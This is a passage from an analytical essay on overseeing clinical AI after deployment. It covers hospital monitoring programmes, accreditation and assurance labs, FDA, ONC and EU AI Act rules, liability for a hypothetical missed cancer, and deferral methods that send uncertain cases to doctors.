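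*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford monitors AI systems after launch. Stanford tracks each system's integrity (whether the software runs properly and hasn't been broken by changes around it), its performance, and its impact on care. A bad result should lead someone to update, modify or shut down the system. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the work, Stanford has written monitoring plans for 12 systems in use. One is a language model used to find inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Stanford reviewed it after a pilot and then expanded its use.

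The same summary mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125%, presumably of the expected value, outside which Stanford considers retraining or retiring a system. How strict this is depends on the measure. An AUC of 0.80 would have to drop below 0.60, not much better than guessing, to leave the band. The AUC of Kopanitsa's drifting sepsis system ended at about 94% of its original value, so it would never have triggered an alarm. The same system's calibration slope fell first to 87% of its original value, still within the band, and later to 70%, which is outside it. Stanford may well use tighter limits for some measures, but a doctor has to know the limits to interpret "within limits".

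Monitoring requires staff as well as rules. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US nonprofit, reports that some organisations assign each system to a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. If each of the three spent four hours a month on each of 12 systems, together they would spend 1,728 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. This rough estimate excludes the initial assessments and any reading of patients' charts to establish what really happened. Stanford HAI notes that most monitoring of radiology AI still depends on people reviewing small samples of cases by hand, so reading charts could easily take more hours than the work counted here.

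### Accreditors, laboratories and registries

Hospitals can leave some of this work to shared bodies. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommended that hospitals establish AI governance, assess risks and bias, monitor the quality of their tools and report safety events confidentially.

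Hospitals pay for accreditation, and losing it can cost them a great deal, so an accreditor can influence them in ways a journal article can't. But an inspector who asks for the monitoring policy learns only whether the hospital has a process, not how many sepsis cases the software misses. AAAiH (2026), an Australian alliance for AI in healthcare, wants accreditation standards for hospitals that use AI, and independent reviews that could form part of existing accreditation. It also says that monitoring AI in routine use needs immediate funding and priority, which suggests that Australia doesn't do much monitoring yet.

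An assurance laboratory would test the software itself. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, and others proposed a national network of such laboratories in *JAMA* in 2023. A laboratory could run rival products on the same patient records and publish each one's results, which would be far more useful to a buyer than separate test reports from each maker. Hospitals would still need local tests, as the Epic sepsis model's varied results show. Shah has also co-written an article calling for recurring local validation in place of external validation.

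Funding these tests is a problem. If makers pay and can choose between laboratories, a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. If hospitals pay, each has an incentive to wait for another to order the test. Public money or a levy on all makers would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to impose either arrangement.

A registry collects results from many hospitals that already use a product. The American College of Radiology, the professional society of US radiologists, runs one called Assess-AI, which gathers AI outputs along with radiologists' reports. If radiologists at one hospital suddenly disagree with the software more often than radiologists elsewhere, the hospital has reason to look for a local fault. But the radiologist and the software read the same image, and if both miss a tumour, the registry will record an agreement unless someone adds the later diagnosis.

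*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) outlines a broader arrangement where hospitals would supply performance data, researchers would keep combining the results, and regulators would use them in their decisions. Professional bodies are at an earlier stage. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that in October the American Medical Association released questions to ask about AI systems that take on clinical functions, and the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group to start work on recommendations. Both efforts are voluntary, and neither will produce error rates for these systems.

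### How many hospitals do this

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% reported monitoring AI after implementation in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. It also says that 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, which it calls a majority, though it is slightly less than half. If both figures refer to the same hospitals, nearly one in ten of those that monitored their AI did not evaluate its accuracy.

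*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which Afshar and colleagues monitored an AI note-writing tool across 20 clinicians and 8,527 patient visits. They measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A hospital could truthfully call this monitoring without learning how reliable the tool is.

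Published deployments look worse than the survey. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil writes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". That goes further than the finding, because researchers may not have described arrangements that existed, especially if they wrote up their project soon after launch. The review does suggest that people who publish on AI deployments give much more thought to building a system than to running it.

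One reason may be that nobody clearly has the job. Luckraj says responsibility is often split between technical, operational and clinical leaders, and *Beyond the algorithm* finds that duties to validate, monitor and correct clinical AI are often not clearly assigned. Another reason may be a lack of funding. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that hardly anyone funds or requires re-evaluation.

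Like Stanford, Duke and Vanderbilt are exceptions. Duke-Margolis (2026) describes a programme at Duke Health that builds evaluation and continuing monitoring into the health system's operations, and Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) presents dashboards for tracking many models at once. All three are large academic centres with data scientists on staff, and if Atreja is right, most hospitals can't do the same.

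### Who checks the testers?

A doctor can't verify a hospital's tests any more than she can verify the software. She didn't see the silent run, and she doesn't know whether the data scientist chose a definition of sepsis that made the results look better. So if she relies on the hospital instead of the software, she may face the same reliability gap with the hospital's tests. This objection applies to Theunissen and Browning's argument that accuracy scores mean something to doctors only if the doctors already have good grounds to trust the institution, because doctors would still need to get those grounds from somewhere.

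It is still worth moving the reliability gap to people who can close most of it. A hospital can follow 10,000 patients, which a single doctor can't do. The doctor then has a much easier question to answer, which is whether the hospital did this work and would have told her about a bad result. She can judge that reasonably well because she knows some of the people involved, can ask to see the figures, and will notice if her reports of missed cases never get a reply.

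The doctor doesn't need to believe in the hospital's goodwill either. She can rely on a tester who has strong enough reasons to be honest, just as the customers in Baier's poisoned shop could rely on the guards without trusting the poisoner. This suggests some conditions to look for.

Independence probably matters most. A team that reports to the executive who bought the software will find it hard to call the purchase a mistake. The team should at least report to someone else, and an outside group should repeat some of its work. Publication also helps because it lets outsiders find errors. Because Wong and colleagues published their test of Epic's sepsis model, Epic could dispute the definition of sepsis they used, and other hospitals could repeat the analysis.

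A hospital's record of withdrawing AI tools is harder to fake than a written oversight policy. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic after nurses complained, so its doctors have evidence that the hospital will switch a system off. A hospital that has approved 40 tools and never restricted or removed one may have chosen very well, but more likely nobody has looked hard enough for problems. Stanford's expansion of its hospice screen is therefore weaker evidence of good oversight than a report that it had shut a system down would be.

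Testers should also face consequences when they are wrong. Laboratories that repeatedly fail outside checks can lose their accreditation. A hospital that approves a bad sepsis predictor may lose a lawsuit years later, or it may face no penalty, since patients seldom find out that software was involved. An assurance laboratory would care more about its reputation if it had to publish every case in which a product it passed later failed.

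None of this proves that a particular test was competent, so some of the gap remains. Hospitals could narrow it further by adapting the control samples that blood laboratories use to check their own tests. Someone outside the monitoring team could secretly give it a month of results from a deliberately worsened version of the software, without showing those results to doctors. If the team raised no alarm, that would be a reason to trust its reassurances less.

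### Hospitals with few patients and no data scientist

Small hospitals will struggle with most of these conditions. AHRQ acknowledges that some already have AI governance teams while others are just starting to explore the tools. IHI says that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor AI comprehensively, and suggests universities and outside consultants as alternatives to hiring. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians to comply with their organisation's AI governance, and adds that smaller organisations may need to establish it. In a practice with three doctors, the doctors would have to do this work themselves, although organisational governance was meant to spare them from it.

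Small hospitals can copy other hospitals' procedures. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* turns one NHS trust's experience with AI for detecting fractures into a checklist that other trusts could use before they launch a system. The trust tried the checklist on some of its other AI projects, but nobody has validated it independently. A checklist saves planning time, but a small hospital may still have too few patients to test a system.

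The hospital in the sepsis example had 500 cases in 90 days. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of cases its software catches, with the usual error rates, it needs about 150 cases, which takes less than four weeks. A small hospital with 25 cases in 90 days would need about 18 months. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 500 cases in 90 days and could detect the fall as quickly as the large hospital. They could also share a data scientist, who wouldn't report to any of the managers who had bought the software.

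Pooling works for faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad update, but is nearly useless for a fault at just one. If the share of cases caught falls from 60% to 50% at a single hospital, the figure for all 20 drops only to 59.5%, too small a change to notice. To catch local faults, a small hospital would do better to monitor the data going into the software. It can count missing blood results and late vital signs across all its patients, not only those with sepsis, without waiting for outcomes. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data were associated with worsening calibration, so a sudden rise in either would be a good reason to phone the shared data scientist, although it wouldn't show how many cases the hospital had started to miss.

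## Regulation and liability rules that put the proof on makers and operators

Testing AI systems is mostly voluntary for hospitals, and a small hospital without a data scientist may have to take the maker's word. Regulators can change this by requiring proof before a product goes on sale and measurements afterwards, and courts can change it by making a maker or a hospital pay for harm that better testing would have prevented.

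| Rules | What the maker must prove before sale | What somebody must measure afterwards | What is left to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, devices that the FDA reviews | Usually that the product is about as safe and effective as an older one | Little, though makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Judging each output, often without local figures |
| US, decision support exempt from FDA review | Nothing to a regulator | Nothing | Reviewing the basis of each recommendation |
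| EU, medical device rules | Safety and performance, with clinical evidence | Safety and performance, under the maker's surveillance plan | Using the product as instructed |
| EU, AI Act (most devices from August 2028) | Accuracy, data quality and a design that people can oversee | How the system works in use, by maker and hospital | Overseeing the system, if the hospital gives her that job |
| Great Britain | Much the same as under older EU device rules | Safety and performance, under the maker's surveillance plan | Using the product as instructed |

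### What the FDA requires of makers

Most AI devices take the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its product with one already on the market. For an image reader, this usually means running the software on stored images with known diagnoses. The FDA can then be fairly confident that the new product isn't much worse than the older one, but the comparison doesn't show how either would perform with a particular hospital's scanners and patients.

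After the sale, makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about. This works reasonably well when an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, but badly when mammography software misses a cancer, because the cancer may be diagnosed years later at another hospital, where nobody connects it with the software. The FDA can order follow-up studies for some devices, but makers have no general duty to keep measuring their software's sensitivity.

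Updates are also a problem because the evidence for the old version may not apply to the new one. A 2022 law lets makers ask the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes, explains how the maker will test them and assesses their risks. For example, the maker of a mammography reader might plan to retrain it for two new scanners, test it on 2,000 stored mammograms, and release the new version only if it catches at least 88% of the cancers. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application to release any version that passes the test.

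This at least commits the maker to a standard before it knows the result. But the test still uses images that the maker chose, and the plan helps a doctor only if someone tells her which version she has and how it scored. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that more guidance on AI is among the FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The FDA hasn't decided how to review generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) considers testing such products somewhat as medical schools test trainees. A maker would first benchmark a product's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results under realistic conditions. According to Mondaq, this confirmation could range from a study of stored patient data, through a silent run, to a randomised trial.

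The paper also raises the possibility that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if makers do more monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains. That could be reasonable for a therapy chatbot, because its benefits take months to appear and no benchmark can measure them. But the maker would have to follow up with people who stop using the chatbot. They may be the ones it failed, so measuring symptoms only in those who stay could make a poor chatbot look good.

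The FDA's paper does not impose duties on anyone yet. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. The comment period closed on 19 October.

### When the doctor's review replaces the regulator's

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software for health professionals from FDA review altogether. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January, explains its reading of the four conditions. Put simply, exempt software

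1. does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
2. works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline;
3. supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement;
4. enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The independent-review condition makes sense for tools whose output doctors can check well case by case. One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to practice guidelines. A kidney specialist can open the guideline, see which line the software applied and notice if it doesn't fit her patient.

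Relying on doctors to review the basis for software's output makes less sense when the output is a prediction. The FDA describes software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, and says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if it otherwise meets the conditions. A surgeon can read which facts went into an estimate of 12% and which studies support the method, but she can't tell from these whether the estimate is right, or whether about 12 in 100 such patients at her hospital die within the predicted period.

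The FDA recommends that makers supply much of what a doctor would need. They should describe the data behind the software, so that she can judge whether it represents her patients, and report the validation results, noting any groups on which the software hasn't been tested. They should also show which of a patient's data are missing and put the information most relevant to the decision first. Such a description could have shown the watch repairer's doctor how few men the test included.

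But if the software is exempt, nobody at the FDA examines this information before the product goes on sale. The maker writes the description, and the law relies only on the doctor's review. She has no raw results, no statistician and perhaps a few minutes. The exemption therefore leaves her to make up for the reliability gap, because her ability to review one recommendation substitutes for someone else's test of how often the recommendations are right.

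The condition also concerns what the maker intends, not what doctors do. The FDA recognises that people over-rely on software, especially under time pressure, and therefore excludes software for urgent decisions. But having enough time evidently doesn't ensure a good review. In the trial in Pakistan, trained doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case and still followed many of the planted errors.

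It is also unclear how much time a decision must allow. A tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events at some point in the future may escape enforcement, while one that predicts them within 24 hours is a device. A sepsis alert seems to belong with the urgent tools. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical", so makers of tools between these extremes have to guess.

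The January guidance also loosened the rules for software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In practice, the maker will often decide whether there is only one appropriate option. A doctor who sees one antibiotic instead of a ranked list of three has to think of the alternatives herself.

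### A disclosure rule that ends in December

Predictive tools inside electronic records briefly had another safeguard. From January 2025, ONC, the US office that certifies records software, required certified products to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of such tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among the attributes who had paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged doctors to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!"

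ONC has abolished the requirement. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October, removes both the attributes and the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. It is probably right about the clinicians, since a doctor with 60 outputs a day won't read 31 facts about the software behind each. But according to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the requirement, and some pointed out that the real readers of the descriptions were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee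 its safety. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement.

Leaving safety to the FDA also doesn't work well for tools that the FDA doesn't review. Some are exempt because doctors can supposedly examine the basis for their recommendations, but ONC has just removed the standard format in which doctors could have found that information. Makers who want the exemption still have reason to provide similar information, but each can choose its own format, and no certification depends on it.

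The rules against discrimination still apply to hospitals and doctors, including when they use software. ONC's leaflet had presented the attributes as a help in complying with those rules. Hospitals may now find it harder to learn which patients their software was developed on.

The US health department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Legal 500 notes that ONC's calculations assume developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices. A hospital that now has to negotiate for the same facts in its contract is therefore unlikely to get cheaper software in return. A large health system can probably insist on getting them, while a rural hospital with 40 beds may have to sign whatever contract the supplier offers. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says ONC may return to AI oversight in a later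 rule, possibly proposed before the end of the year, but it's unclear whether this would restore any disclosure.

### European duties that haven't started

Berz notes that most diagnostic AI belongs to the middle risk classes, IIa and IIb, of the EU's medical device rules. Its makers must satisfy a notified body, which assesses products on behalf of the authorities, and must keep collecting safety and performance data after the sale. However, the rules require a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and products in the highest class. Doctors may therefore never see the evidence on a typical AI image reader, even if it is thorough.

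The EU's AI Act would give more of it to hospitals. The Act treats medical devices that need outside assessment as "high-risk" if AI is the product or one of its safety components. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Under Article 13, the maker's instructions must give operators the accuracy it found in testing and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people.
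- Under Article 14, makers must design a system so that people can oversee it. Overseers should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system.
- Under Article 26, operators must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

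Article 13 comes closest to closing the gap, but it directs the information to the operator, usually the hospital, which has to pass the relevant parts on to its doctors. A doctor whose hospital allows her to override the software but reprimands her for doing so often arguably lacks the authority the Act requires, so Article 26 could also help her. Article 14 is less promising. Designers can remind a radiologist about automation bias, but experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough to overcome it.

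Both sets of rules require technical documents, risk management and monitoring after sale, and the Act lets makers combine the paperwork and go through a single assessment. The Act mainly adds requirements on training data, logs and human oversight.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties wouldn't apply directly. If that becomes law, a hospital might not get the Article 13 information even in 2028, unless the Commission writes similar duties into the device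 rules.

Great Britain still bases its device law on older EU rules, and its hospitals currently have no counterpart to Article 13 to rely on. It strengthened makers' duties to monitor their products in June 2025. That September its regulator, the MHRA, announced a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission sought evidence on questions including how to divide responsibility between makers, healthcare organisations and individual professionals. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026) reports that, at a conference in October, American and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI.

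### One missed cancer

Liability rules apply after harm occurs, but they also affect what makers and hospitals do beforehand. Suppose a 56-year-old bus driver has a routine mammogram. The hospital's software gives it a low risk score, the radiologist agrees, and she goes home. Sixteen months later she finds a lump, and the cancer has spread. A prompt diagnosis would have given her an 85% chance of living another ten years, but her chance is now 45%. Her losses come to €400,000.

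The hospital installed a new scanner three months before the mammogram. The software's sensitivity then fell from 90% to 80%, and nobody measured the drop. The patient could seek compensation in several ways, though no country offers all of them in this form.

| Route | Whom she claims against | What she must prove | What the other side must do | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The radiologist or the hospital | Carelessness, and that it caused her harm | Answer her evidence | The hospital or an insurer |
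| Negligence, with an indemnity from the maker | The radiologist or the hospital | The same | The hospital must show the maker that it kept to the contract | The maker, up to any limit in the contract |
| EU product liability | The maker | A defect, her harm and the link between them, with help in difficult cases | Disclose evidence and disprove any presumption | The maker or its insurer |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital | That screening missed a cancer it could have found, and that the delay harmed her | Show that the miss was unavoidable or harmless | The hospital, which may recover money from the maker |

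English law is a good example of ordinary negligence. To win against the radiologist, the woman has to show that no responsible body of radiologists would have passed the image. If the tumour was faint, she will probably lose. She might do better against the hospital by arguing that it should have tested the software after changing the scanner. She must then show that the new scanner, rather than the software's ordinary error rate, caused the miss. If the change added misses without preventing any, the share of misses it caused is

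(miss rate after − miss rate before) / miss rate after = (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 50%

A court needs it to be more likely than not that the failure caused the harm, so 50% isn't quite enough. If sensitivity had dropped to 75%, the share would have been 60%. Judges are wary of such arguments. Berz discusses a case about contraceptive pills in which the court considered whether a doubling of the risk would be enough, and she says such reasoning needs sound and complete data. In the bus driver's case nobody has that data because the hospital never tested the software, so she lacks the evidence that this failure harmed her.

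Courts can hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it, but Berz shows that this has limits. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court drew no conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had been obliged to keep it. A legal duty to monitor AI could therefore help patients even where a hospital ignores that duty, because a judge could hold the missing monitoring figures against the hospital.

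The size of the harm can also defeat a claim. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a delayed cancer diagnosis reduced a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. The bus driver, who started at 85%, is in a stronger position.

The new EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly covers software and would let her claim against the maker without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so an AI reader that the hospital bought in 2025 would normally stay under the old rules. If a country misses the deadline, her position is less certain.

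She still has to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A single missed cancer doesn't prove this, because software that achieves the 90% sensitivity its maker promised will still miss one cancer in ten. But if the maker listed the new scanner as compatible and the software catches only 80% of cancers with it, she has a good argument.

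The directive helps her prove it. Once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the maker has to disprove it. This could decide a close case like the one with the scanner. A mistake by the radiologist doesn't reduce what the maker owes her, though the maker may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

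A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires makers to explain a system's limits, might be such a rule, since a radiologist who doesn't know those limits is more likely to miss a cancer. But its duties for medical devices have been postponed until August 2028 at the earliest, so a woman whose cancer the software misses in 2027 can't use a breach of them to establish the presumption.

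A contractual indemnity would change much less for her. The maker promises the hospital to cover certain claims, but she still has to win against the hospital or radiologist first. If the contract also requires a new test after every scanner change, the hospital has broken it and may have to pay the whole €400,000 itself. If the hospital kept to the contract but the maker capped the indemnity at €100,000, the hospital pays the other €300,000. An indemnity properly protects a doctor only if it covers the doctor by name or role and has no such conditions or caps.

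Enterprise liability means that the organisation running an activity pays for the harm it causes, whoever made the mistake. If this covered every missed cancer, the hospital would have to pay even for tumours that nobody could have seen. Sweden's patient insurance avoids this by covering, roughly, injuries that an experienced specialist could have avoided, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Under such a scheme, the bus driver's case would depend on whether the tumour was visible, and she wouldn't need to prove anything about the scanner. Berz also sees a place for no-fault compensation in limited areas where it isn't practical to establish who caused the harm.

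Making hospitals pay for avoidable misses on the same terms, whether by radiologists or software, seems the fairest version of the liability rule for doctors, and it gives hospitals a good reason to measure misses. A hospital would save money by finding out which combination of radiologists and software misses fewer, and it would want to know soon if misses doubled after it installed a new scanner. But a small hospital could face a few large claims in one year, so it would need insurance, and an insurer that charged every hospital the same premium would remove much of the incentive.

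### A maker that accepts liability

The American company Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), software that detects diabetic eye disease. In 2018, after a clinical trial, the FDA authorised it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at a GP's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or having another test in a year.

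The company accepts liability for the software's output if the practice uses it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance to cover this. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that all makers of autonomous AI should do the same. A GP who orders the test usually can't read the photographs well enough to correct the result, so it would be unfair to hold her liable for errors in it. She is still responsible for what she can control, such as not using a screening test on a patient who has suddenly lost vision, and making sure patients who need a specialist get an appointment.

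Accepting liability gives the maker a financial interest in accuracy. The expected cost per examination is roughly

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × share of misses that lead to a payment × average payment

In an invented example, 10% of patients have the disease, sensitivity is 90%, one miss in 100 leads to a payment, and the average payment is $300,000. The expected liability cost is then $30 per patient. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the cost doubles to $60. The maker or its insurer would want to discover the drop quickly, whereas a maker that had disclaimed all liability would lose nothing until customers noticed.

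A company's promise to accept liability is still weaker evidence than a published test. The company could offer it because its product is excellent, or because few patients learn of a miss. If only one in 1,000 misses led to a payment, covering the same software would cost just $3 per examination, and the fall in sensitivity would add another $3. Accepting liability also doesn't mean paying for every miss, since a patient who sues may still have to prove a defect or negligence.

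Makers of assistive software have less reason to offer such terms. When a radiologist also reads the mammogram, the maker can argue she should have caught the error. A doctor may therefore be better protected when software works without her than when she has to check it.

### Slower access, defensive makers and duties on paper

Requiring more proof can delay software that would have helped. If software that reads mammograms finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a one-year delay in a region that screens 100,000 women a year leaves about 100 cancers undetected for longer. Lawmakers evidently take this concern seriously, since both the EU's postponement and ONC's rule reduce the work required of makers.

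But the delay does harm only if the software is as good as the maker believes, and the test would establish whether it is. A silent run like the 90-day one for the sepsis predictor can provide some of the evidence fairly quickly. For cancer, where outcomes take years, the FDA's idea of accepting less early proof in exchange for later monitoring is more attractive. It would work better if the permission to sell expired on a fixed date unless the maker had published the monitoring results. Without that deadline, the maker can start selling at once, and doctors may never see the results.

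Makers who must pay damages for missed cancers but not for false alarms may also set their software to flag more patients. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that a lower threshold raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% but reduces specificity from 95% to 88%. The software then finds 3 more cancers but raises about 700 more false alarms, which add to radiologists' work and worry healthy women.

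This is a good reason not to hold makers liable for every miss. Holding them liable instead for falling short of a stated sensitivity and specificity would remove most of the incentive, because they couldn't improve one figure by letting the other slip. Some defensiveness would even be welcome. If a maker states that it has hardly tested its software on men, it may only be protecting itself, but the watch repairer's doctor still gets the warning she needs.

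It is harder to prevent makers and hospitals from meeting their duties only on paper. A maker can publish 31 attributes that nobody reads. A hospital can send a radiologist on a course, name her as the overseer and still give her 60 outputs a day to review. ONC's experience with the attributes supports this objection, but it is at least as good a reason to require a shorter, more useful description as to require none.

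Rules that require results are harder to satisfy in this way than rules that require documents. Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, gives some idea of the difference. It concerns insurance rather than diagnosis, but its records show what happened after people reviewed the AI's decisions, which a policy document promising human oversight could not show. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI hadn't.

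The same records show why the duty has to include publication. In the first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. They didn't announce the demands, and the public found out only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

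## Technical means of reducing what doctors must check

A hospital's tests can show that 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, but a doctor with 60 drafts to sign still doesn't know which three or so contain the errors. Several technical methods could narrow down which drafts she needs to check, or find weaknesses in the system before she uses it. Most of them use another program to do part of her checking, so they help only if that program is right often enough.

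### Deferral

A system with deferral hands a case to a doctor when its confidence is too low. In the simplest version, the software gives each answer a confidence score, such as the probability it calculates for that answer. The maker or the hospital runs the software on old cases with known outcomes, counts the errors at each confidence level and picks a threshold. In use, a doctor checks only the answers that score below the threshold.

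Take the clinic whose software produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and suppose that the 200 least certain outputs contain 35 of the errors. About one in six of these is wrong, compared with one in 53 of the other 800. If doctors check only the 200, they catch more errors than by checking everything when

35 × d₂₀₀ > 50 × d₁₀₀₀, or d₂₀₀ / d₁₀₀₀ > 50 / 35 ≈ 1.43

where d₂₀₀ and d₁₀₀₀ are the shares of the errors in front of them that they catch in each case. At the same time per output, they also finish in a fifth of the time.

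| Outputs the doctors check | Time per output | Total time | Share of errors caught, among those they see | Errors caught | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2 minutes | 33 hours | 15.8% | 8 | 42 |
| 200 least certain | 2 minutes | 7 hours | 15.8% | 5.5 | 44.5 |
| 200 least certain | 2 minutes | 7 hours | 22.6% | 8 | 42 |
| 200 least certain | 10 minutes | 33 hours | 90% | 31.5 | 18.5 |

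The last row is the best argument for deferral. The doctors work as long as they did when they checked everything, but catch about four times as many errors because they have time to work out each answer themselves.

Doctors might catch a larger share of the errors they see even without extra time, since people pay more attention when errors are common. They might also catch a smaller share, because cases that are hard for the software may be hard for doctors too. Deferral sends doctors only 70% of the errors, so it can't match doctors who already catch more than that by checking everything. The emergency doctors who removed 82% of unsupported statements would catch 41 of 50 errors by reading everything, but at most 35 by reading only the uncertain outputs.

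The figure of 35 out of 50 is invented but plausible. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), software that classified brain tumours on MRI was right about 96.3% of the time. Setting aside the least certain 5% of scans raised accuracy on the rest to 98.0%. Per 1,000 scans, that means about 37 errors without deferral and 19 with it, so the 50 deferred scans contained roughly half of the errors.

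Results depend heavily on how the software measures its uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compared methods for software that outlines structures in medical images. When people could review only the most doubtful 10%, one method reduced errors by 43.2% and another by 14.7%. A hospital therefore can't tell how much protection a product offers from the claim that it "defers uncertain cases" alone.

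A model's estimate of the probability of disease can itself be more or less certain. In RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Sarah Verboom says that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so her team calculated a separate uncertainty score for each mammogram.

### Choosing between the doctor and the software

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how accurate the doctor is. If software is 70% sure of an answer and doctors are right about such cases only 60% of the time, deferring to them makes errors more likely. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, addressed this with a program called CoDoC. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

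CoDoC learns from old cases for which it has the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. Once someone has decided how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, it estimates for each score whether the AI or the clinicians were more likely to be right. It smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases don't determine the result. It then sends a new case to clinicians if the AI's score falls in a range where clinicians did better. It doesn't need access to the AI's internal workings, so a hospital could add it to a product that it isn't allowed to modify.

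On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, found as many cancers and needed about a third as many readings. The researchers also tested it on chest X-rays from Dhaka with five commercial tuberculosis screening products. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them and didn't help with the other two.

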